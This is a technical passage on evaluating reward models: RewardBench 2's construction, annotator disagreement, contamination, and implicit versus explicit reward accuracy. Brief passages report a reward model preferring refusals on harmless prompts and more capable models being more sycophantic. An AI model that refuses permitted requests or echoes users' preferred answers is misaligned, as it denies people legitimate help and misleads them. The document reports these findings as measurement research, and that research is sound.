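By 2025, the first RewardBench had two weaknesses: its prompts came from tests that developers also used to evaluate finished chat models, and top scores were approaching 100%. Malik and colleagues built a successor in which about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from WildChat users, and they found no overlap with twenty widely used tests. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, each with its own labelling method.

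| Domain | Prompts | How the makers established the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Software checked the added constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a human check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, and people checked half the items |
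| Focus | 495 | Models answered altered prompts to produce off-topic replies |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote and checked the items with help from models |

In the factuality domain, strict labelling removed about 30% of the items because the two judges disagreed on them. Malik and colleagues also compared planted errors with mistakes that models had made unprompted, and reward models detected the unprompted ones less reliably. This supports Frick and colleagues' objection to planted errors. The final set still mixes both kinds, because unprompted mistakes alone would have provided too few items.

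In the precise instruction following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a strong model's excellent answer that breaks the constraint might be compared with a weak model's poor answer that obeys it, and it would be unclear which should count as correct. The team also removed the most extreme constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them made the answers worse. In the safety domain, they left out whole categories of requests where developers disagree about what a model should do.

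Setting three incorrect answers against the correct one lowers the score for guessing to 25%, which leaves more room below a perfect score. The format also lowers the scores of competent models, even if their ability to judge a pair is unchanged, because a model fails an item if it gets any of the three comparisons wrong. A model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would score 70% if its mistakes never fell on the same item, and 90% if they always did. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and some of that drop probably comes from the format.

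The Ties domain tests whether a model has strong, arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, which a single pair with one right answer cannot show. A model that greatly prefers "red" to "green" as a colour of the rainbow would push a policy towards "red" for no reason.

The changes since 2024 can be compared side by side:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers compared at once | Main source of labels | Chance level |
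|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, four main sections | 2,985 | 2 | Existing tests and model pairings, checked by hand | 50% |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 | 2 | One user's vote per pair | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 | 2, or up to 32 | Automatic checks | 50% for pairs |
| RMB | about 3,200 | 2, or at least 3 | GPT-4 Turbo's ratings | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 4, more in Ties | Software, models and people | 25% outside Ties |

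### Disagreement between annotators

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurately any model can predict their labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's preference data. The highest possible accuracy is above this figure, because a perfect predictor would choose the majority's favourite in every pair and be wrong only when the label came from someone in the minority.

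Suppose opinion on every pair splits 75.5% to 24.5%. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree 63% of the time (0.755² + 0.245²), while a predictor that always picks the majority answer matches a random annotator 75.5% of the time. If instead people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, annotators still agree 63% of the time, but the best predictor also reaches only 63%. With this level of agreement, the highest possible accuracy is therefore between about 63% and 76%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

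Lambert and colleagues' estimate of 60 to 70% for older human test sets roughly fits this range. Some explicit reward models scored about 75% on RewardBench's Prior Sets section. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the section weights its four datasets equally and the Stanford portion contains only pairs with widely different ratings, which are easier to order.

How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators compared the same answers. For overall quality, annotators were split over which answer was better in 46% of pairs, whereas 87% of the harmlessness judgements were fully consistent. When a dataset records only one label per pair, a 5–4 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

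Scores on PPE's human votes are hard to interpret because each pair has only one vote. In 2024 the best entry, a group of language models judging together, matched 68.6% of the votes, and the best reward model matched 66.6%. It is impossible to tell from the data how much of the remaining mismatch, roughly a third of the votes, is error by the models and how much is disagreement between users.

### Labels written by models

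Model-written labels are cheap and consistent, but they may differ from what people prefer. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a random sample of pairs from RMB and RewardBench. In RMB, GPT-4's ranking matched the human one in 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. For RewardBench, the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. RewardBench's higher harmlessness figure is unsurprising, because choosing between a refusal and a harmful reply is easier than choosing between two safe replies.

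Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with RMB's labels on 83.8% of helpfulness pairs. If the human check is representative, people agreed with only 75.4% of those labels, so in at least 8.4% of pairs the model's choice was counted as correct even though the human judges rejected it. The human judges were not always right either. On RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, many of which include a wrong answer designed to look good, human judges agreed with the benchmark's order only 72.4% of the time, and in some of the mismatches they may have mistaken the wrong answer for the better one.

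A benchmark's labels may also favour models related to the one that produced them. GPT-4o had the highest overall score on RMB, whose labels came from GPT-4 Turbo. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the helpfulness pairs, so this bias can't fully explain the results.

Benchmark labels can also come from the same source as the training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on about 270,000 preferences labelled by GPT-4o, which also helped to label the factuality and safety domains of their benchmark. For one starting model, training on this data gave scores of 74.3% on factuality and 81.1% on safety, compared with 62.9% and 88.0% for a training set from the company Skywork AI. A shared labeller therefore does not guarantee a higher score, although it might have helped with factuality.

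### Length and other accidental cues

Lambert and colleagues limited the length of chosen answers so that favoring long answers would not raise a model's score. For one AlpacaEval subset, they picked two models of different quality whose answers averaged 1,790 and 1,774 characters.

Automatic checks do not remove length cues by themselves. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer answers. It scored near 50% on most of PPE's checkable tests but only 31% on programming, so the wrong program is usually the longer one. Always choosing the shorter program would score about 69%, ignoring pairs of equal length. Only one of the 15 reward models and judges in their main comparison did better than that on the programming pairs.

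The origin of an answer can be another cue. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions are reference answers and the rejected ones come from a version of GPT-4, so a scorer could do well by recognising the difference in writing style without following the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of their reasoning pairs may contain such accidental correlations. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that each family of reward models ranked answers from its own base model somewhat higher than other families did. They drew the answers in RewardBench 2 from 20 models to limit how much any family could gain from this bias.

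### Overlap with training data

The best-documented contamination of RewardBench was accidental. In September 2024, Skywork AI released a set of 80,000 preference pairs, and reward models trained on it reached the top of the leaderboard. Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that the set overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap came from Magpie, a method that generates new instructions by giving a language model an empty chat and letting it write the user's part. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained its model on some of the benchmark's prompts, so the model reproduced them instead of inventing new ones.

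Skywork then released version 0.2, which, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, leaves out samples that share a run of more than seven words with RewardBench. The effect on scores seems to have been small. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists 93.8% for Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter model, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists 94.3% for version 0.2 of that model. Either the copied prompts had contributed little to the score, or paraphrases that the filter could not detect had the same effect as the copies.

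A public benchmark can also lose value without any copying, because developers keep the models and datasets that do well on it. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. As scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which also suggests that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark.

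New prompts solve the problem only temporarily. RewardBench 2 is now public too, so its items can enter later training sets. PPE's human half is easier to renew, because Chatbot Arena can supply new votes on newer models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed test set in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They rewrote existing prompts, collected new answers and, for every two of ten reward models, selected the ten answer pairs on which the two models' margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the 450 pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Skywork's second series came last, agreeing with the judge 25% of the time, although it ranks far higher on RewardBench 2. The test covers only extreme disagreements and relies on a single model's judgement, so it does not measure ordinary accuracy, but it does show that a ranking on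 a fixed set may not hold where reward models differ most.

### Use in 2026 and room for improvement

Researchers still use all four benchmarks. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) reports results on both versions of RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues' September paper uses RewardBench 2, PPE and RMB. Many papers add RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, and RMGAP extends the comparison to users with different tastes. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticizes the established sets for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness for training, and not testing whether a reward model captures what different users want.

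Scores on the original RewardBench have little room left to improve. In 2024, the leading open model scored 76.8% on Chat Hard, then the most difficult main section, but Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model later reached 91.4%. Several models now score about 95% overall, though these newer totals usually leave out Prior Sets and so are not directly comparable with the 2024 overall scores. Some pairs in the data are faulty, so the last few points may not be worth pursuing.

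Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model from July 2025, is a useful reference point for the newer sets because it has the highest average in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It scores 78.2% on RewardBench 2, 81.2% on RMB's pairs, 75.1% on PPE's correctness pairs and 70.6% on PPE's human votes. These scores are not records, since a sibling model based on Llama 3.1 does better. The comparison includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but none of the strongest language models of 2026.

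The gap between a model's score and 100% is most informative where software can verify the labels. In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score on RewardBench 2, at 77.2%, but it scored only 55.3% on precise instruction following. Few of those failures can be due to differences in taste, because a program can check whether an answer obeys the constraint. Where the labels are human votes, a score of 70.6% could be close to the highest achievable score or well below it, and finding out would require several votes on each pair.

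## How these tests differ from tests of general capability

Tests of general capability measure what a model can do after all its training. An implicit reward measures only how preference training changed the model's probabilities, so a model can answer nearly every factual question correctly and still have a reward accuracy near 50%.

### Three measurements on one question

An evaluator can ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and check whether its written answer names Canberra. This tests what a user would see, but a single sampled answer can be right by luck, and for open-ended requests somebody has to judge the text.

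MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 academic subjects, offers four options for each question. The evaluator usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its choice, so the model writes nothing and no judge is needed. However, a model may pick Canberra from a list as Australia's capital and still write "Sydney" without one. A model that can write the correct answer may also lose the point because it handles the lettered format badly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws a similar distinction between failing to generate a fact, such as answering "London" when asked for the capital of France, and failing to verify one, such as rejecting the statement that the capital is Paris.

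To test an implicit reward on the question of Australia's capital, the evaluator labels "Canberra" as the chosen answer and "Sydney" as the rejected one, then checks whether training raised the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney". This comparison does not measure what the policy and the reference model have in common.

### Knowledge from before preference training

Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward shows what drops out:

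log[ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ] = log[ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] + (reward margin) / β

The left side measures how strongly the policy favours the chosen answer. A multiple-choice test depends on the whole left side, while reward accuracy depends only on the last term.

Suppose preference training taught a model to be polite and shifted its probabilities for short factual answers slightly, in directions unrelated to the facts:

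| Question | Correct answer, before and after | Wrong answer, before and after | Log ratios, correct and wrong | Pair ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra: 90.0%, 89.1% | Sydney: 5.0%, 5.05% | −0.010, +0.010 | No |
| Largest planet | Jupiter: 95.0%, 95.5% | Saturn: 2.0%, 1.9% | +0.005, −0.051 | Yes |
| Author of *Emma* | Austen: 92.0%, 91.5% | Brontë: 4.0%, 4.1% | −0.005, +0.025 | No |
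| Symbol for gold | Au: 97.0%, 97.2% | Ag: 1.0%, 0.98% | +0.002, −0.020 | Yes |

This model writes the correct answer about 93% of the time and would get all four questions right in a multiple-choice test, but its reward accuracy is only 50%.

Prior knowledge cancels out of the score, but it can still help the model learn. If the training pairs favour correct answers, the model can use what it knows to favour correct answers to new questions. In theory, a policy that had fully learned a reward one point higher for correct answers would, with β = 0.1, multiply the odds of Canberra against Sydney by e¹⁰, about 22,000, however confident the reference model already was. Flat log ratios therefore mean that preference training did not teach the model to favour correct answers on these questions, but they don't show whether the model knows the answers.

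The subtraction also removes differences in probability that have little to do with quality. As *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out, a common string gets a higher probability in many contexts because it is common. "Sydney" probably has this advantage over "Canberra" in both the policy and the reference model, so the subtraction removes it. The effect on accuracy can be large. In a preliminary study with Tülu 2 models, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the implicit reward ranked 76.3% of human-labelled pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities ranked 46.2% correctly.

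### RewardBench without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models on RewardBench twice, once with the log ratio and once with the policy's probabilities alone. The table shows the change in points for five of the models when the reference model was left out, and the average change for all 14.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Four-section average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
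| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 | −15.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 | −15.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 | −18.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 | −4.5 |
| Average of all 14 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 | −11.6 |

Safety and Chat Hard scores fell for every model. Reasoning scores rose for 11 of the 14 and never fell by more than 1.6 points. This is roughly the pattern to expect from the cancellation. A model sees a lot of code before preference training, so its own probabilities may already favour a working program over a buggy one, and subtracting the reference removes that advantage. Most of a model's training on when to refuse comes in the later stages, so its effect remains in the difference from the reference.

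Nous-Hermes's Safety score with the reference is 82.3% in the paper's main results, so its score without the reference was about 34%. This figure is approximate because the two tables come from slightly different runs. A scorer that always preferred the less cautious answer would also get 34%. Preference training seems to have moved the model towards the benchmark's refusals without making them more probable than the harmful replies.

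The Reasoning score may hold up because of how its pairs are built, regardless of what the model knew beforehand. Half of that score comes from code pairs, in which the two answers hardly differ in length or style. In the other sections, the policy's probabilities alone favour short answers. But this bias does not explain the fall in Safety. If refusals are usually the shorter answers, the bias should raise the score on the two thirds of pairs where caution is correct.

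The origin of the texts may also contribute. Many of the harmful replies come from Dolphin, which is built on Mistral 7B, and their wording may be similar to that of a related model such as Nous-Hermes. But the Tülu models, which are built on Llama 2, also lost more than 30 points. Scoring the same pairs with the reference model's probabilities alone would directly test whether the knowledge came before preference training. If the reference model already assigned higher probabilities to the working programs, it must have had that knowledge beforehand.

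Even for reasoning, a model's own probabilities do not reliably indicate which answer is correct. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied Qwen and Olmo models on six tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. Within a test, answers with higher probability were often more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. But they found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness among answers to the same prompt, which are what a preference pair compares. RewardBench's code pairs may be an unusually easy case, because the two programs in each pair are almost the same.

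The Qwen chat models are the closest real case to the four-question example. On the Chat section, where most pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, Qwen1.5 7B Chat scored 53.6% with the reference and about 89% without it. The policy usually gave the better answer a higher probability, but the log ratio favoured that answer only slightly more often than chance. Perhaps the reference model already favoured the better answers just as strongly. But Qwen's developers disclosed little about their training, so the evaluators may also have used the wrong reference. The model's 90.4% on Reasoning does not rule out a wrong reference, because a mismatch affects the score less when two answers share almost all their tokens.

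Some preference-training methods do not subtract a reference model's log-probability. *SimPO*, a 2024 alternative to DPO, has no reference model and uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the reward. If a benchmark scores such a model by its training reward, the score also reflects what the model learned before preference training, so it is not directly comparable with a DPO model's score.

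### Asking the model which answer is better

A model can also judge a pair of answers in words. Lambert reprints a standard prompt with instructions to act as an impartial judge, ignore the order and length of the answers, briefly explain the comparison, and end with a verdict for A, B or neither. This method has no reference model, so the judge can use everything it has learned, but it also has to understand what judging involves.

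Small models often have difficulty answering explicit questions, and linguists met the same problem when testing models' grammatical ability. They can compare the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or ask the model which sentence is better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats these as different measurements, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) finds that the extra demands of a question in words can hide a small model's abilities.

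Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared a model's verbal judgement with its implicit reward on the same pairs. They trained Mistral 7B in three rounds. In each round the model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them in words and then went through DPO on the resulting pairs. The two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs:

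| After round | Disagreement on pairs used in training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two unrelated scorers would also disagree half the time. The result is surprising for the training pairs, since the implicit reward learned from verbal judgments by the model's previous version. Zhou, Guo and colleagues say the implicit reward usually fits those judgments closely, so most of the disagreement is between the new verbal judge and the old one.

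A simple explanation is that the verbal judge was nearly guessing. On RewardBench, it was right on about 50% of the pairs for which it gave a usable verdict, and the implicit reward did better. A judge that guesses disagrees with any other scorer half the time, regardless of that scorer's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that this small model was a poor judge, but provides little evidence about whether a competent judge would agree with its own implicit reward. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, verbal accuracy was about 60%. When the two methods agreed, they were right more often than either was overall, so they did not simply repeat each other's mistakes.

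Chen and colleagues also found that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters improved more when they used the implicit reward to label their own answers than when they were prompted to judge them.

Larger models can be much better verbal judges. In 2024, a version of GPT-4 scored 84.3% on RewardBench when judging in words, while the implicit reward of Tülu 2 DPO 70B scored 76.1%. Tülu is a weak verbal judge. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) measured its agreement with GPT-4o at 0.255, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This corresponds to agreement on about 63% of pairs if each position wins equally often. The paper used different pairs from RewardBench, so the 13-point gap between Tülu's two results is only suggestive.

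A count of disagreements also leaves out how confident each method is. *RankAlign* (2025) uses a finer measure for a related problem. Across many candidate answers, it correlates the log-odds of a model writing an answer with the log-odds of the model saying "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. Log ratios and verbal verdicts could be correlated in the same way.

### Correlation with general capability

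If more capable models always scored higher on preference tests, those tests would add little to existing capability tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether alignment and safety tests have this problem. They ran a set of chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and the scores on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both.

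| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A model judge's ratings of written answers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between written answers | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games (higher is safer) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer (higher is safer) | −0.67 |

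The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. The tests of what models tend to do gave different results, and the more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest distinguishing knowledge from propensity, but warn against relying on the distinction without measuring the correlation.

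MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena evaluate the answers that models write. The closest evidence on how general capability relates to scoring existing answers comes from Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They turned 40 chat models into explicit reward models using the same preference data, then compared their RewardBench scores with their scores on 33 standard benchmarks. Many of the correlations were 0.8 or higher, but they were low for the Chat section, where all the models scored about 90 to 95%, leaving little variation to correlate. The capability tests were less useful for finding the very best starting models.

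It is unclear how far this applies to implicit rewards. An explicit reward model can use any knowledge in the language model's internal representation, without subtracting a reference model's log-probabilities as an implicit reward does. The few results for implicit rewards at several model sizes are mixed. On RewardBench, Tülu 2 DPO's score rose with size, from 71.7% at 7 billion parameters to 73.4% at 13 billion and 76.1% at 70 billion. Qwen1.5 Chat scored 68.7%, 69.8% and 68.2% at 7, 14 and 72 billion, with no overall gain.

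A model's ability to judge answers verbally correlates closely with the quality of its own answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a fixed comparison model's, and then by how well they predicted GPT-4o's verdicts on other answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 after excluding about half of the answer pairs, on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With those pairs included, the correlation was 0.79. Both rankings relied on GPT-4o's verdicts, so part of the correlation may reflect how closely each model's preferences match GPT-4o's.

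The relationship is also weaker for individual models. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that across model families, the model that is better at answering is not always better at checking answers. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at checking.

### Whether to treat preference accuracy as a separate property

The best argument for treating the implicit reward separately is that preference training can change a model's behaviour a great deal while its capability scores stay nearly the same. Zhou, Guo and colleagues tried a training method that pushes the model's verbal judgement and implicit reward to agree. Over three rounds, Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The change barely showed in its MMLU score, which went from 60.0% to 59.7%, or in its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which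 went from 36.6% to 36.5%.

Capability training can also lower a preference score. Ahrabian and colleagues built explicit reward models from successive versions of Tülu 3 8B. On the Reasoning section, the reward model built after supervised fine-tuning scored 85.8%. The score fell to 80.1% after DPO and to 78.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last drop surprised the researchers because that stage was meant to improve mathematics, and they noted that fewer than a third of the section's pairs are mathematical.

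Many benchmark pairs test capability by design. A model has to be able to tell a working program from a buggy one, or a true statement from a false one, before it can prefer the better one. Someone who wants to know how well people will like a model's answers may not need a preference test. IFEval uses software to check whether answers obey formatting instructions, and in Liu, Liu and Cohan's comparison of 23 models, it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Their own tests of verbal judgement had correlations of 0.86 and 0.89, but combining either with IFEval gave 0.95.

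How much these tests differ from tests of general capability depends on the pairs. Success on a refusal pair depends largely on what developers taught the model to do, so a capable model can fail. A code pair requires the model to notice a bug, but an implicit reward does not count whether the model already noticed it before preference training. For pairs that depend on taste, capability may help very little. On RMGAP, where the right answer depends on the style a user wants, Zhou and Li measured a score of 55.4% for the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO, with all four subject areas between 54% and 57%.

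## How well implicit rewards rank answers compared with explicit reward models

Explicit reward models have usually ranked answers more accurately than implicit rewards. The gap was wide in the first large comparison, the 2024 RewardBench results, for which Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 models. The best, ArmoRM, is an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0%. Explicit models took the first seven places among open models, and the best implicit reward, from StableLM 2 12B Chat, came eighth with 77.4%. The implicit reward from Tülu 2 DPO 70B scored 76.1%, although that model is almost nine times as large as ArmoRM.

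### Results by section

| Model | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | implicit | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 77.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
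| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | implicit | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 55.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | implicit | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 | 69.8 |

On Chat, good DPO models match the best explicit ones. Tülu 2 DPO 70B even beat ArmoRM there, by two pairs out of 358.

Explicit reward models and DPO models differ most clearly on Prior Sets, the older test sets of mostly human judgements. Among the 20 best open models, every explicit reward model scored between 71 and 76% on them, and every DPO model scored between 48 and 56%. Some explicit models, such as UltraRM 13B and PairRM according to Lambert and colleagues, had an advantage because their developers had trained them on other parts of the same datasets. But the Starling reward models had no such training, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4%. A version of GPT-4 that gave its judgements in words scored 70.9%. So a model can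 predict these labels without training on the datasets, but the DPO models mostly could not. The Qwen chat models did worse than guessing, with the three larger sizes scoring 41 to 43%. The section has about 17,000 pairs, so chance can't explain scores that low.

On Chat Hard, the implicit rewards of three DPO models were better than the explicit reward model ArmoRM at ranking down good answers to the wrong question, but worse on ordinary pairs. In 134 of the pairs, the rejected answer responds to a different question from the same dataset. Qwen1.5 14B Chat ranked 83.6% of these correctly, SOLAR 10.7B 80.6%, Tülu 2 DPO 13B 71.6% and ArmoRM 67.9%. On the 100 ordinary pairs from the same source, ArmoRM ranked 93% correctly and the three DPO models between 71% and 75%.

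Success on trick pairs does not always come from understanding the prompt. The smallest Qwen chat model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 62.9% on Chat Hard but only 35.5% on Chat. A score that tends to be higher for the less polished answer would produce this pattern, because the polished answer is usually right in Chat and often wrong in Chat Hard. This tendency cannot fully explain SOLAR's result, since SOLAR also ranked 81.6% of the Chat pairs correctly. DPO models also differ widely on a single type of trick. On 92 pairs for which GPT-4 wrote the misleading question, Zephyr 7B Gemma scored 17.4% and Qwen1.5 14B Chat scored 62.0%.

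On Safety, the errors of DPO models go in opposite directions. The table shows three of them on the XSTest pairs:

| Model | Dangerous prompts: prefers the refusal | Harmless prompts: prefers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 51.3% | 92.4% |

Tülu's implicit reward balances refusal and compliance, Qwen's favours refusing too often, and Zephyr's favours compliance. Explicit reward models vary in the same way, from the permissive UltraRM 13B to Starling-RM-34B, which scored above 93% both on prompts that should be refused and on prompts that should be answered. Refusal behaviour therefore seems to depend more on the preference data than on how a model computes its reward.

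### Model size

Larger Tülu models ranked answers better. Overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and more than half of that gain came from Safety, which rose from 73.3% to 83.9%. Reasoning improved by only 2.3 points. Even the largest Tülu model scored below RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model a tenth of its size.

The Qwen 1.5 chat models improved from 55.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 68.7% at 7 billion and then stopped improving. Between 7 and 72 billion, the Chat score rose by almost 9 points while the Reasoning score fell by 5. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's answers were too unlike the data these models were trained on, though an incorrect reference model is another possibility.

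A large model does not necessarily have a good implicit reward. Contextual AI released seven DPO models built on the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Their overall scores ranged from 49.7% to 57.3%, and the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, scored lowest.

### What the leaderboard leaves uncontrolled

The 13-point gap between ArmoRM and Tülu 2 DPO 70B cannot come entirely from how the two models compute their rewards. ArmoRM builds on Llama 3 and Tülu on the older Llama 2, and their developers used different preference data. Unlike a standard explicit reward model, ArmoRM also scores several aspects of an answer separately.

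FsfairX, a standard explicit reward model with the same Llama 3 base as ArmoRM, scored 83.6%. Among models with the older Mistral 7B base, the explicit reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3% and the implicit reward of Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO scored 74.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. Without Prior Sets, the gap is 2.6 points, and StableLM 2 12B Chat scores higher than RM-Mistral-7B. The training data differ in each of these comparisons.

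Training data can matter more than the remaining gap between implicit and explicit reward models. According to Lambert and colleagues, Hugging Face's DPO models Zephyr 7B alpha and beta differ only in how the developers filtered the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Alpha scored 74.3% on Safety and beta 61.0%, which the paper attributes to the removal of refusals from the data. On Chat, beta was ahead by almost 4 points.

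Developers also commonly train explicit reward models for one pass through the data and DPO models for more than one. DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model, while explicit reward models have no comparable constraint.

### Training both kinds on the same data

To isolate the effect of the method, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same three language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Their paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, repeats the comparison on each of three training sets. Two contain human preferences, with 115,000 pairs from Anthropic and 22,000 from Chatbot Arena. The third, UltraFeedback, has 340,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

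Each trained model then ranked held-back pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five other sources. These were the two datasets it had not trained on, a further set labelled by GPT-4, human judgements of summaries, and human judgements of answers written with the help of a web browser. The numbers below are accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data | Language model | Own dataset: implicit | Own dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
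|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Gemma 2B | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| | Gemma 7B | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Anthropic | Gemma 2B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| | Gemma 7B | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| | Gemma 7B | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
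| | Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The two methods rank answers about equally well on familiar data. The explicit model won 52% of those comparisons, and average accuracy over the nine rows is 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit one. Under distribution shift, the explicit model won more than 90% of comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that, across all their shifted tests, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

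In the table, explicit models drop by about 10 points when tested outside their own dataset, and implicit ones drop by about 13. Both drops are far larger than the gap between the two methods after the shift, so choosing the better method will not make up for training a scorer on the wrong kind of data.

The result was also less uniform than a 90% win rate suggests. Lin and colleagues report Gemma 2B's accuracy on each test set, and the implicit reward was ahead on 4 of the 15 shifted sets, by about 1 point or less. The explicit model's largest leads were about 5 points, for example when it was trained on Anthropic's data and ranked pairs from Chatbot Arena. The win rate probably compares averages over several test sets.

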